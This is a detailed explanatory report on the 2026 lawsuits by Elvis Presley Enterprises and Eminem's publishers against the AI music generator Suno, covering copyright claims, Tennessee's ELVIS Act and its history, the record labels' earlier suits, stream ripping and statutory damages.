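# The Elvis Presley and Eminem copyright and voice lawsuits against Suno

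## Suno, the plaintiffs and the rights in dispute

On 6 November 2026 two groups of music rights holders filed separate suits against Suno, the company behind a popular AI song generator, in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California. Elvis Presley Enterprises leads one group, which alleges that Suno copied 859 musical works without a licence and that its generator imitates Presley's voice in breach of the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's 2024 Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act. Eight Mile Style, which publishes hundreds of Eminem's songs, and Martin Affiliated filed the other suit over 269 works. Both groups allege that Suno trained its models on their music and that users can now generate songs that copy it. Suno has argued in earlier cases that US copyright law permits its training.

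### What Suno does

Suno is a Massachusetts startup. *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno's copyright wars won't matter* (Lazarus, 2026) describes a service that returns a complete song within seconds of a typed request and requires no instruments or production skills. The request can be as loose as a genre and a mood, or it can include lyrics, which the user need not have written. When the big record companies tested Suno for a lawsuit in 2024, they typed in style terms such as "1950s rock and roll" and "energetic male vocalist" along with the words of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". Users can also upload audio. The current models, which Suno released in September 2026 as v6, accept text, audio, images or video as prompts, according to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026). They can also rework part of an existing song or blend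 several sources into a mashup. A smaller version, v6-mini, is open to everyone, while v6 and a less predictable variant, v6-wild, are for paying subscribers.

What a user enters into Suno matters for the lawsuits, because someone who pastes in a famous lyric has supplied part of the resemblance, while someone who types only a style has not. Suno says that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names or songs, and that it works with outside firms to screen uploaded audio and lyrics, in a statement quoted in Henderson's (2026) *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*. The Presley plaintiffs say that users can get Presley's voice by naming him.

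Suno has disclosed little about how it builds its models, but developers of music generators tend to use similar methods. They gather a very large collection of recordings and pair each one with text, such as its lyrics, genre and instruments. Software compresses the sound into long strings of numerical codes, each representing a short piece of audio. The developers then train a neural network to predict hidden codes from the surrounding codes and the text. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can produce a new string of codes to fit a request, and a decoder turns that string into sound. Some systems instead start from random noise and refine it step by step, but they also depend on a large stock of recordings. The finished model consists of the adjusted numbers rather than stored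 songs, though such models can sometimes reproduce stretches of their training data, which researchers call memorisation.

Copyright law can treat the making of an AI music generator as several acts. The developer obtains recordings, stores copies, processes them and sells a service that produces new audio, and a court could find some of these steps lawful and others not. The storing and processing are less disputed than one might expect. *Suno is now worth $5.4 billion* (Goldman, 2026) notes that Suno and its rival Udio have both acknowledged training on copyrighted recordings. Both companies defend the practice as fair use, and both have asked courts to keep the size of their training sets confidential. For v6, Suno names Warner Music Group, BMG and the distributor Believe as partners in developing the new models but, as Constantin pointed out, has not said which catalogues it used or how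 much of them. Suno is retiring the older models, but that will not by itself dispose of claims about how it made them.

Suno was a large business by the time of the two filings. In July 2026, Lazarus put its lifetime users at over 100 million, with 2 million paying subscribers, $300 million in annual recurring revenue (current subscription income scaled to a year) and 7 million new tracks a day. The subscriber and revenue figures, which work out to about $150 a year per subscriber, date from February, so they probably understate Suno's size in November. Investors put in more than $400 million in June at a valuation of $5.4 billion, up from $2.45 billion the previous November, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026).

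### Who is suing

Elvis Presley Enterprises, which headlines often loosely call Presley's estate, manages the commercial use of his name and image. It has been part of Authentic Brands Group since 2013. Authentic, a privately held New York company, buys the rights to brands and famous people, including Marilyn Monroe and Muhammad Ali, and earns its money by licensing them. The investment manager BlackRock became its largest shareholder in 2019, and the private equity firm CVC and the investment firm HPS bought large stakes in 2021. Presley's daughter, Lisa Marie, kept a 15 per cent interest in Elvis Presley Enterprises when she sold control of it in 2005. The plaintiff is therefore mainly a licensing business, and an unlicensed imitation of Presley's voice competes with what it sells.

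Music publishers are also plaintiffs. A music publisher controls songs as written works, licenses them for recordings, films and advertisements, and collects the royalties. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) distinguishes the Presley companies from the "Raleigh plaintiffs", who are named after the independent publisher Raleigh Music Publishing and hold exclusive control of the rights to hundreds of songs. The 859 works are the combined total for both groups, and many of them have nothing to do with Presley. When Presley's rights holders sued the AI company Anthropic two weeks earlier, they listed 274 of his songs. If they are relying on roughly the same songs here, well over half of the 859 works are associated with other artists.

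Eight Mile Style is a Michigan company whose catalogue includes "Lose Yourself", "Without Me" and "The Real Slim Shady". Martin Affiliated shares the claim to those songs, and the two companies together sued Apple in 2007 and Spotify in 2019.

Eminem is not a plaintiff. The Express Tribune's *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue AI music generator Suno* (2026) made this clear the day after the filing, but the line under So's headline wrongly identifies the rapper himself as suing. This matters because a publisher can sue over the words and music it owns, but has no claim to the performer's voice. Eminem might have such a claim, but he has not brought one. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* blurs the distinction in its summary, which describes both sets of rights owners as complaining about the artists' "voice, image and likeness". The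 Elvis plaintiffs seek a remedy for the imitation of his voice as a legal wrong in itself, whereas the Eight Mile suit uses the songs that sound like Eminem as evidence of copying.

### Three rights in one song

"Johnny B. Goode" is a useful example for distinguishing these rights, partly because the record companies used it in their own case against Suno. Chuck Berry wrote the song and released his recording in 1958. Presley sang it on stage in Las Vegas in 1969, and his label put that performance on an album.

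The composition is the song's melody and words, and its copyright covers every performance of the song, whoever sings it. According to Suno's court papers, which Moreno (2025) discussed in *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges To AI Music Suits*, that copyright belongs to BMG Rights Management and Music Services. Suno emphasized that neither was a party to the record companies' suit.

The sound recording is one particular captured performance, and it has a separate owner. Universal Music Group owns Berry's recording, and Sony Music, which owns Presley's old label RCA, owns Presley's 1969 version. (Recordings from before February 1972 get their federal protection from a special 2018 statute, but the remedies are much the same.) The owner can stop others from copying the recorded sounds, but not from making a new recording that imitates them, however closely. Moreno gives the example of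 Taylor Swift, who could re-record her old albums even though someone else owned the originals. Similarly, Presley's label needed a licence for the composition but not for Berry's recording. US law makes that licence available to anyone who wants to release a cover of a published song and pays the set royalty.

Federal copyright does not cover Presley's voice, as distinct from anything he sang. Protection for a voice comes from state law, through the right of publicity. FindLaw, in an article about another suit against Suno, explains this right as protection against unauthorised commercial use of a person's name, image, likeness, voice or other identifying features. States differ on whether the right continues after death. In Tennessee it does, and the ELVIS Act added voice to the state's publicity statute.

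Suppose Suno generates a version of "Johnny B. Goode" in a voice that listeners take for Presley's. The owners of the composition can object to the use of the melody and lyrics, and Elvis Presley Enterprises can object to the use of the voice. Sony owns the recording that the new track most resembles, but it has no claim over the resemblance unless the track contains sounds from that recording. It can still complain that Suno copied the recording to train the model. If the generated song has a new tune and new lyrics, the owners of the composition have no claim over the output either, which leaves the voice claim as the only one about the output.

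The November suits therefore differ from the record companies' cases. In their 2024 suit, the labels offered imitations as evidence that Suno had trained on their recordings, and Suno replied that the labels had expressly declined to call any of its outputs infringing. Owners of compositions and voices can challenge the outputs themselves, because imitation can infringe what they own.

The most specific account of how rights are divided in the Elvis suit comes from a weak source, a reading of both complaints that ChatGPT-6 wrote and Hetzscholdt (2026) published in *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno*. On that reading, Elvis Presley Enterprises alone owns the rights in Presley's identity, including his voice, and the publishers are suing over compositions. The report by So is consistent with this, and so is the history of Presley's business. He wrote almost none of his material, but publishing companies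 set up around him took a share in many of the songs he recorded, so people on his side of the business came to own compositions. Eight Mile Style and Martin Affiliated claim only compositions. Neither suit is based on ownership of the famous recordings. Sony holds Presley's and Universal holds most of Eminem's, and both companies are pursuing Suno separately.

### The federal claims

The basic copyright claim is direct infringement. A plaintiff has to show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant itself copied protected expression from the work, rather than helping or profiting from someone else's copying. A company that copies in good faith still infringes, though its state of mind affects the damages it pays. Training usually involves copying whole works, and the dispute is over whether the law excuses it. For a generated song, the plaintiff has to show that the new song is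 substantially similar to protected parts of the old one, which do not include common chord progressions or stock rhythms. The parties may also dispute who did the copying when a user wrote the prompt and Suno's computers produced the audio.

The circumvention claim concerns how a defendant obtained a work. It comes from Section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998 to give digital locks legal protection. Streaming services let people listen to songs without giving them a file, and stream ripping bypasses the services' restrictions to save a permanent copy. Section 1201 forbids bypassing a measure that controls access to a work. If a measure only prevents copying, the law forbids making or supplying tools to bypass it, but not the bypassing itself. Anyone can play a song on YouTube for free, so a defendant can argue that the measures that prevent downloading control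 copying rather than access.

The rights-information claim is based on Section 1202, which protects data that accompany a work and identify it, such as its title, writer, owner and terms of use. The plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally removed or altered such data without permission, or distributed works knowing that someone had done so. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would encourage, enable or hide infringement. A company that discards labels because its training software has no use for them may have removed the data intentionally and still dispute that it knew, or had reason to know, that doing so would have any of those effects.

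Against the infringement claim, Suno's main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. The defendant carries the burden of establishing it, and judges weigh four factors that Congress listed in Section 107:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it does something new with the work or merely replaces it;
- the nature of the original, with creative works such as songs getting more protection than factual ones;
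- how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was;
- the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

Courts have no formula for combining the factors. The first and last tend to decide cases, and a lawyer Moreno interviewed said courts have called market harm the most important. The factors can also favor opposite sides. A music generator copies whole songs, which are highly creative works, but its developer can argue that the copies serve a new purpose and that the public never hears them.

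Even a successful fair use defence would not defeat every claim against Suno. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, so it would not defeat a Tennessee claim over a voice, and it is doubtful whether it applies to Section 1201 claims. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court whose rulings bind judges in California held that bypassing an access control can be unlawful even if no infringement follows. The court left open whether fair use could be a defence to such a claim. Suno could therefore win on fair use for training and still owe money for how it obtained the music.

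The amount of money at stake depends largely on statutory damages, which Congress set so that a copyright owner can recover without proving its losses. An owner may instead seek its actual losses and the infringer's profits, but these would be very hard to calculate for a training set of this kind. To receive statutory damages for ordinary infringement, the owner must generally have registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began.

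| Claim | Unit of award | Statutory damages |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | Each work, however many copies | $750 to $30,000; up to $150,000 if wilful; as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know |
| Circumvention (Section 1201) | Each act | $200 to $2,500 |
| Rights information (Section 1202) | Each violation | $2,500 to $25,000 |

The potential damages in a copyright case therefore depend on the number of works. At the maximum rate for wilful infringement, 269 works come to $40.35 million, which is evidently the basis for the figure in The Source's *Eminem's Publisher Sues AI Platform Suno for Over $40 Million* (2026). The 859 works in the Elvis suit come to $128.85 million. Law360 reports that the plaintiffs want hundreds of millions in statutory damages, but even $200 million across the two suits would require adding the other federal claims at the top rate, with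 one violation of each kind for every work. At the minimum rate for infringement, all 1,128 works would bring $846,000. Judges and juries have wide discretion within this range, but most of it is available only if Suno infringed wilfully, which is hard to show against a company that had a serious argument for fair use when it made the copies.

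## How Tennessee came to protect a dead singer's voice, 1977 to 2026

Tennessee's law on voices grew out of a dispute over Presley souvenirs. When Presley died in Memphis on 16 August 1977, no Tennessee statute or court decision had settled whether a famous person's control over the commercial use of his name and face passes to his heirs. *State ex rel. Elvis Presley Intl. Memorial Foundation v. Crowell* (Koch, 1987), the state appeal ruling that eventually answered the question for Presley, traced this "right of publicity" to 1953, when a federal appeals court in New York first treated it as separate from the right of privacy. The right of privacy protects a person's feelings, so it makes sense for it to end at death, but the right of publicity protects income and can be sold, so it looks more like property that heirs might inherit.

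### The federal cases

Presley had signed away the commercial rights to his name and likeness before he died. They belonged to Boxcar Enterprises, a Tennessee company in which his manager, Colonel Tom Parker, held 56 per cent of the shares and Presley 22 per cent. Two days after Presley's death, Boxcar gave a company called Factors an exclusive licence to put his name and likeness on merchandise, for a guaranteed minimum of $150,000. Presley's father signed as executor. The next day an Ohio company, Pro Arts, brought out a poster of Presley headed "In Memory". Pro Arts had bought the copyright in the photograph from the newspaperman who took it, but Factors objected that Pro Arts had no right to sell Presley's likeness.

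Factors sued in New York and won an early injunction, which the federal appeals court there upheld. Judge Ingraham (1978), in *Factors Etc., Inc. v. Pro Arts, Inc*, reasoned that Boxcar owned the right and Presley had only been entitled to a share of the income, so his death should not end the company's right. He thought that ending it would give Pro Arts a windfall and make the licence Factors had paid for almost worthless. The court tied its ruling to Presley's exploitation of the right while he was alive. It also rejected Pro Arts' argument that the poster was a comment on a newsworthy event.

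A non-profit foundation in Memphis was raising money for a bronze statue of Presley and giving an eight-inch pewter replica to anyone who donated $25 or more. Factors said that this amounted to selling statuettes. A federal trial judge let the foundation build the statue but barred it from distributing the replicas. In 1980 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose region includes Tennessee, reversed that decision. Judge Merritt (1980) wrote in *Memphis Development Foundation v. Factors Etc., Inc.* that the right of publicity was "not inheritable" and that anyone could profit from a celebrity's name after the celebrity's death.

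Merritt found no Tennessee authority on the question and decided it on policy. He argued that people pursue fame for success, money, the respect of others and the pleasure of using their talents, and that the prospect of their heirs licensing it adds little motivation. The law does not let anyone inherit a reputation or an office, and nobody can sue for defaming the dead. The press and the public also help to create fame. Merritt also listed practical questions about an inheritable right, such as how long it would last, whether it would cover politicians and generals, and when it would conflict with free speech.

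His point about incentives is hard to dispute in Presley's case, since Presley probably wouldn't have recorded less in 1956 because his executor might not control the bubble gum cards. But heirs can usually inherit what a person owned whether or not the prospect of inheritance motivated that person, so the disagreement was over whether a person can own fame.

Pro Arts returned to court in New York with the Memphis ruling and won. All three judges now agreed that Tennessee law governed, because Presley had lived there, Boxcar was a Tennessee company and its contract with Factors chose that state's law. Two of them deferred to the Sixth Circuit because Tennessee is in its territory. Judge Newman (1981), in *Factors Etc., Inc. v. Pro Arts, Inc*, wrote for the majority that he would probably have upheld an inheritable right if he had sat on Tennessee's supreme court. Judge Mansfield dissented,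 arguing that the Sixth Circuit had not interpreted any Tennessee law, so there was nothing to defer to. The same year, in a case about a Presley impersonator, a federal court in New Jersey held that the right would pass to heirs under that state's law, which gave Presley's heirs better protection there than in Tennessee.

### The 1984 statute and the Crowell case

The Tennessee legislature responded with the Personal Rights Protection Act of 1984. Presley's estate had pushed for the bill, and Rowe notes in *The Wonder of Two* that commentators called it the "Elvis law" and saw it as a reaction to the Sixth Circuit's decision. The act gave every individual a property right in his name, photograph and likeness, and let that right pass to heirs whether or not the person had made money from it. It defined an individual as a human being "living or dead", which Rowe reads as covering people who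 had already died. The act did not mention voice, and its prohibition covered only advertising, merchandise and fundraising.

Three years later the state's own courts addressed Presley's right. Some of his fans had formed a charity, the Elvis Presley International Memorial Foundation, to support a trauma centre in Memphis. The estate offered them a free licence to use his name, subject to eight conditions. They declined the offer, and in February 1981 the state gave them a charter under that name anyway. In 1985 the estate set up a similarly named foundation to pay for a fountain across the street from Graceland, Presley's home. The fans sued to dissolve it. Elvis Presley Enterprises, which the estate had created in 1981, joined the case and argued that the fans had no right to the name.

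Judge Koch agreed with the estate that the right had survived Presley's death and thought that the Sixth Circuit had got Tennessee law wrong. His argument was that Tennessee takes an expansive view of property, and that a celebrity can use, sell and make contracts about the right of publicity while alive. It is therefore property, and it passes to heirs as other property does. He added six reasons of policy:

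- people should be free to leave what they own by will;
- nobody should reap where someone else has sown;
- celebrities expect to be building an asset for their families;
- licences would lose much of their value if the right ended at death;
- the public should not be misled about endorsements;
- organisations should not compete under deceptively similar names.

The last two would justify a ban on misleading uses, but not on honestly labelled souvenirs. The others assume that fame is property, which Merritt had denied. Koch could point to an asset of obvious value. By 1987 Elvis Presley Enterprises had licensed 76 products, Graceland drew about 500,000 paying visitors a year, and the business brought in roughly $50 million annually, of which the estate received about $4.6 million.

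Koch sent the case back to the trial court to consider whether Elvis Presley Enterprises had waited too long to object, so the estate did not win outright. It had known about the fans' charity for more than four years, had publicised its activities and had regularly bought tickets to its annual banquet.

Koch also based the decision on common law, which judges develop case by case, and expressly not on the 1984 Act. The state's supreme court has not ruled on whether the common-law right still exists alongside the statute, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Tennessee*, a reference guide last updated in March 2025. A federal trial court held in *Marshall v. ESPN* (2015) that the statute had replaced it. Rowe disagrees, pointing out that Koch recognised the right three years after the legislature acted and that the statute makes its remedies additional to any others. If the common-law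 right survives, judges could extend it to voices without being bound by the statute's wording, but no Tennessee decision has done so.

### How long the right lasts

Under the statute, the right belongs exclusively to the individual for life and to the heirs or other successors for ten years after death. They can then keep it for as long as they use it commercially. To end it, a challenger must prove that the successors went two years after the initial ten without using the person's name, photograph, voice or likeness. Right of Publicity Roadmap says the drafting is not entirely clear, but interprets it as allowing a right that never expires. Copyright, by contrast, ends on a fixed date even if its owner is still using the work commercially.

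The ten-year term after Presley's death ended in August 1987. His successors have licensed his name and image ever since, so on this reading they still hold the right.

In 2024 the legislature made the right harder to lose by expanding "use" to include the commercial availability of a recording or film in which the person is readily identifiable. A forgotten singer's heirs might therefore keep control of her voice because one of her old albums is still on a streaming service. But the section refers to non-use by heirs and assignees, and the new definition does not specify who must be selling the record. If only a record company is selling it, an opponent could argue that the heirs have not used the right. This uncertainty matters little for Presley, whose successors use the right themselves.

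### The ELVIS Act

The legislature passed the ELVIS Act on 7 March 2024, Governor Bill Lee signed it two weeks later, and it took effect on 1 July. Armstrong Teasdale's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyrights* (2024) reported that the act was meant to protect musicians from AI, particularly from cloning services that let users make unauthorised works in other people's voices. William Lamberth, the House majority leader and a sponsor of the bill, said that lawmakers supported responsible development of the technology but could not let it threaten the livelihood of "an entire industry". His statement appears in *PHOTOS*, the State of Tennessee's collection of statements from the signing.

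The Act amends and renames the 1984 statute. Its main addition defines voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it contains the person's actual voice or a simulation. Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), the text as signed, does not use the term "artificial intelligence", and the definition does not require a computer, so a human mimic can also produce a simulation. The definition does not require that anyone be fooled either, so a song openly labelled as an imitation of Presley could still contain his "voice". It does not specify how many listeners must recognise the singer, or how much help they may get from a title or a familiar song.

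#### What it forbids

Section 47-25-1105 of the Tennessee Code now bars three kinds of conduct, each of which requires some form of knowledge. One of them, commercial use, was already unlawful under the 1984 Act. A person may not knowingly use someone's name, photograph, likeness or, since 2024, voice without consent "for purposes of advertising products, merchandise, goods, or services", for fundraising or to solicit purchases. A car dealer who ran a radio advertisement imitating Presley's voice without consent would break this rule, and so would a charity that used the imitation to ask for donations.

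Under the Act, anyone who "publishes, performs, distributes, transmits, or otherwise makes available to the public" a voice or likeness, knowing that the individual or the heirs did not authorise it, is also liable, even without a sale or advertisement. The wording covers a fan who clones Presley's voice, has it sing a new song and posts the result online for free. Right of Publicity Roadmap regards the change as a significant expansion, because federal courts had limited the 1984 Act to advertising and promotion, excluding performances, websites and creative works. Read literally, the new rule also covers a Presley impersonator who posts a video of his stage act, so the exemptions are important.

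The last prohibition covers anyone who makes available an algorithm, software, service or device whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness, and who knows that the person did not authorise this. An app sold as a way to turn the user's singing into Presley's voice would be a clear example. The wording fits some of the services that prompted the law less well. The developer of a service that clones any voice its users upload could argue that it does not primarily produce any particular individual's voice. The same difficulty arises for a general music generator such as Suno.

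#### Who may sue

The individual can sue while alive, and after death the heirs, executors or buyers of the right can sue. The right is freely assignable, so a company such as Elvis Presley Enterprises can hold it.

The 2024 Act also lets a record company sue if it has contracted for a recording artist's exclusive services or has an exclusive licence to distribute recordings of the artist's performances, even if it does not own the publicity right. Sony, whose label RCA had Presley under an exclusive contract from 1955, might therefore be able to use the Act against imitations that copyright does not let it challenge. However, the Act does not address contracts with artists who have since died.

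#### Remedies

Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), which marks the changes on the full text of the statute, shows that the legislature mostly kept the 1984 remedies and extended them to voice. A court can order a defendant to stop, impound the offending materials during the case and have them destroyed at the end. It can also authorise the seizure of "all instrumentalities" used in the violation. The drafters in 1984 presumably meant printing plates and moulds, which the statute mentions. It is an open question whether the phrase could also cover a trained model or the computers that run it.

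A successful plaintiff can recover actual damages, plus any profits from the violation not already counted in those damages. The section mentions "statutory damages" but sets no amount, so the Presley side would have to prove how much it lost because of the imitation or how much Suno earned from it. Its best evidence of loss is probably the price it charges for a licence.

A court can award triple damages and lawyers' fees only if the defendant knowingly violated the rights of a member of the armed forces. Presley served in the Army from 1958 to 1960, but the provision probably does not cover someone who left the forces so long before the violation.

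Any of the three kinds of conduct is also a crime, a Class A misdemeanour punishable by up to 11 months and 29 days in jail. The state can confiscate physical goods that violate the Act.

#### Exemptions

The Act lists five uses that it treats as fair:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage;
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody;
- the portrayal of a person as himself or herself in a film or other audiovisual work, unless the makers intend to give the false impression that it is an authentic recording, and succeed;
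- fleeting or incidental use;
- advertisements for any of these works.

A biographical film in which an actor sings as Presley would normally fall under the film exemption. There is no equivalent exemption for audio-only works, so the maker of an audio drama would have to rely on another exemption or directly on the First Amendment.

These exemptions protect less than they appear to. They apply only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment", and a state law cannot punish protected speech even without an exemption. A parodist who relies on them still has to win the constitutional argument. The 1984 Act had a shorter list but gave journalists more protection, because it exempted news, public affairs and sports coverage without this condition.

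A separate provision protects newspapers, broadcasters and other advertising media that carry someone else's unlawful advertisement. Until 2024, they lost that protection only if they actually knew that the use was unauthorised. They now also lose it if they reasonably should have known.

### The Johnny Cash suit

On 25 November 2025, the trust that controls Johnny Cash's publicity rights sued Coca-Cola under the Act in federal court in Nashville over a television advertisement for the college football season. American Songwriter's *Johnny Cash Estate Sues Coca-Cola Under New Tennessee Law* described the suit, which did not involve AI, as the first major case under the Act and identified the singer as Shawn Barker, a professional Cash tribute performer. The trust alleged that Coca-Cola's advertising agency had hired a tribute singer specifically to get as close as possible to Cash's voice,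 according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025).

The claim was about as simple as a voice claim can be, because it concerned a commercial advertisement. The trust needed the new definition of voice but not the broader prohibitions that the legislature added in 2024. It cited Coca-Cola's past deals with musicians, including Taylor Swift, as evidence that the company knew it needed permission. Cash died in 2003, so the initial ten years of protection had passed and continued use was important. Music Business Worldwide's *Johnny Cash estate hits Coca-Cola with ELVIS Act lawsuit over sound-alike singer* mentions that the estate had licensed his voice for Super Bowl advertisements and runs a museum in Nashville. The trust also sued under the state's consumer protection law and the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which covers false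 endorsement. It said that the advertisement had confused some consumers.

Coca-Cola answered the complaint on 8 May 2026. It admitted that the male singing voice in the advertisement was not Cash's, but denied using a sound-alike. It also argued that the trust had no standing to assert the rights, that the First Amendment barred the claims, and that federal law preempted the state-law claims, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash 'sound-alike' claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit*. The company asked Judge Waverly Crenshaw to dismiss the case permanently and award it lawyers' fees, as American Songwriter's *Coca-Cola Denies Claims in Johnny Cash Estate Lawsuit* reported.

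In early December 2026, the two sides agreed to end the suit. Callahan's (2026) *Johnny Cash Estate Reaches Final Verdict With Coca-Cola in Vocal Impersonation Lawsuit* has a misleading headline, because the article describes an agreement, not a verdict. In Italy, Fabretti's (2026) *Johnny Cash* also reported that the dispute was over. The agreement sets no precedent on whether a human imitation counts as a "simulation", or on the free speech and preemption defences, which Suno could also raise.

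No court appears to have interpreted the ELVIS Act in any other case. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026) summarises a ruling in a suit that independent artists brought against Suno. That ruling disposed of a claim under Tennessee law, but the claim relied on the state's consumer protection statute. The Elvis suit may therefore require a judge in California to interpret the Act with no earlier decision to follow.

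### The NO FAKES bill

*From Graceland to Capitol Hill* (June 2025) credited Tennessee's law with guiding bills in other states and in Congress. The main federal proposal is the NO FAKES bill, which would create a national right to control digital replicas of a person's voice and visual likeness. Senators from both parties first introduced it in July 2024, and its sponsors introduced a revised version in both houses in April 2025. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on it that May. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

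The 2025 version is narrower than Tennessee's Act in that it covers only computer-generated replicas, so it would not cover a human tribute singer like the one in the Cash case. It would also end the right no later than 70 years after death, which for Presley would be 2047. The bill would leave in force state laws on digital replicas if those laws existed at the start of 2025, so it would not by itself displace the ELVIS Act.

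## The record labels' suits and Suno's fair use defence, 2024 to 2026

Suno had been in court with the major record companies for more than two years when the Presley and Eminem publishers sued it. The new plaintiffs complain about the same training, so much of what Suno has admitted and argued in the labels' suits will also be relevant to their cases. No American court has yet decided whether that training was fair use.

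### The first suit

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts on 24 June 2024. Their trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), coordinated the case with a similar one in New York against Suno's rival Udio. The labels listed about 560 recordings and alleged that Suno had copied these and many more to train its models.

In letters before the suit, Suno had called its training data confidential and defended training as fair use, so the labels had to infer the copying from Suno's output. They tested Suno with the lyrics of "Johnny B. Goode" and other famous records. According to UMG Recordings and Sony Music Entertainment's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which restates the original case, Suno produced 29 songs in the style of Chuck Berry's record and ten with the big vocal leap on the word "great" from Jerry Lee Lewis's "Great Balls of Fire".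 The prompt "70s pop" produced vocals very similar to ABBA's. One song opened with the short signature sound that the producer CashMoneyAP puts on records, although the prompt had not mentioned him.

The labels also quoted Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor in Suno. He had told *Rolling Stone* that he probably wouldn't have invested if Suno had started out with label deals, because he thought it needed to build the product "without the constraints". The remark could help the labels argue that any infringement was wilful, though it does not prove that Suno broke the law.

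Suno (2024) did not deny the copying when it answered the complaint on 1 August. Its lawyers wrote that the training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. These tens of millions of recordings "presumably included" some that the labels owned. Moreno reported that the RIAA called the answer a major concession.

Suno disputed the tests, pointing out that Spotify has hundreds of recordings of "Johnny B. Goode", so a generated song with the same tune does not show that Suno trained on Chuck Berry's version. It added that the similarities were largely features of the composition, which the labels did not own. This is a good defence against a record company but a weak one against music publishers, who are suing in both of the November cases. Suno's lawyers also suggested that the labels had infringed the copyright in the composition by entering the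 lyrics. That would put the blame on the user, but it can be right only if making a song with Suno can infringe a composition.

Suno based the rest of its answer on Section 114(b) of the copyright statute, which permits imitations of a recording. Congress created the rule in 1971, when it first gave recordings federal protection. Suno said the record industry itself wanted the limit because labels feared lawsuits over new records that merely sounded like old ones. Suno concluded that its songs were lawful however closely they resembled the labels' recordings, and that copies made in creating a lawful product are fair use.

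### How stream ripping entered the case

In its 2024 answer, Suno did not name the source of its recordings but said it had respected paywalls and password protections. In May 2025, Suno told the labels that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with free programs such as YT-DL and YT-DLP, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. Both statements can be true, since most of YouTube has no paywall. But YouTube's terms forbid permanent, unrestricted downloads, and the site has a technical measure against them.

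The measure is called the rolling cipher. A YouTube video has one address for the page viewers see and another for the media file, and YouTube hides the second behind a formula it changes from time to time. The labels allege that Suno's tools got past the cipher, and on 19 September 2025 they asked for permission to add a circumvention claim, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Record Labels Ask to Add 'Stream Ripping' Claim in AI Music Suit* (2025). A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books, which showed how much a company could have to pay because of how it acquired training data.

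Suno's lawyers called the new claim an attempt to get around fair use. The labels argued that Suno had broken the law on circumvention whatever the court decided about fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Labels fire back at Suno's attempt to dismiss YouTube stream-ripping claims*. Judge F. Dennis Saylor allowed the claim on 18 August 2026. By then only Universal and Sony remained in the case, as Warner had settled in November 2025.

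Suno (2026) answered the amended complaint on 1 September and formally admitted that it had obtained training audio from YouTube "using YT-DLP". It did not admit circumvention, denied having acted unlawfully, and said that it did not know what YouTube had intended its technology to do. The admission binds Suno only in this case, but plaintiffs in other cases can use it as evidence.

Suno's answer listed 13 defences, two more than in 2024. Both new defences concern the labels' right to bring the circumvention claim. Suno says the labels are not persons "injured" by any circumvention, presumably because the measure belongs to YouTube.

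Suno also pleads that any infringement was innocent, which could lower the damages. This looks like one of its weaker defences, because the labels say their YouTube uploads carried the copyright owner's name and the ℗ symbol for a protected recording. Suno's belief in fair use better supports an argument that any infringement was not wilful than an argument that it was innocent.

### The fight over 61,000 recordings

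During the exchange of evidence, the labels gained access to Suno's training data and searched it with Audible Magic, a service that identifies recordings by their sound. In UMG Recordings and Sony Music Entertainment's proposed *Second Amended Complaint* (2026), they reported finding millions of their own recordings. On 21 May 2026 they asked to add 61,026 of these to the suit. The complaint was the "second" because their earlier request to add stream ripping was still pending.

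The matches made the earlier tests much less important as proof of copying. Suno kept trying to keep the total number of files secret. The labels replied that a figure slightly more exact than "tens of millions" could hardly help a competitor, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony urge court to reject Suno's bid*.

Suno opposed the expansion on 4 June. It accused the labels of a familiar music industry tactic: suing over a few representative works, then multiplying the list as the exchange of evidence is ending. It said that after two years it deserved a decision on fair use. The labels blamed the delay on Suno, which had been slow to hand over its data. On 29 June the judge in the New York case against Udio refused to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to the 333 already in dispute, and Suno sent that ruling to Saylor within days. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over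 61,000 recordings could shape the future* put the theoretical maximum damages for infringement at more than $9 billion with the extra recordings and about $84 million without them.

Saylor also refused. He wrote that the scale of the alleged infringement was no defence, but that adding so many works would slow and complicate the case. He thought a fair use ruling would probably resolve the main issue and that Suno was entitled to a timely one. The labels could sue separately over the additional recordings, and that case would probably be assigned to him too.

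### The second suit

Universal, Sony and nine Sony affiliates sued on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, again for infringement and circumvention, and the court assigned the case to Saylor. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), from a site that tracks AI copyright cases, explains that the labels had named only 560 recordings in 2024 because Suno would not disclose what it had trained on.

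The number of recordings makes a large difference at every rate of statutory damages:

| Damages per recording | First suit (560) | Second suit (60,202) |
|---|---|---|
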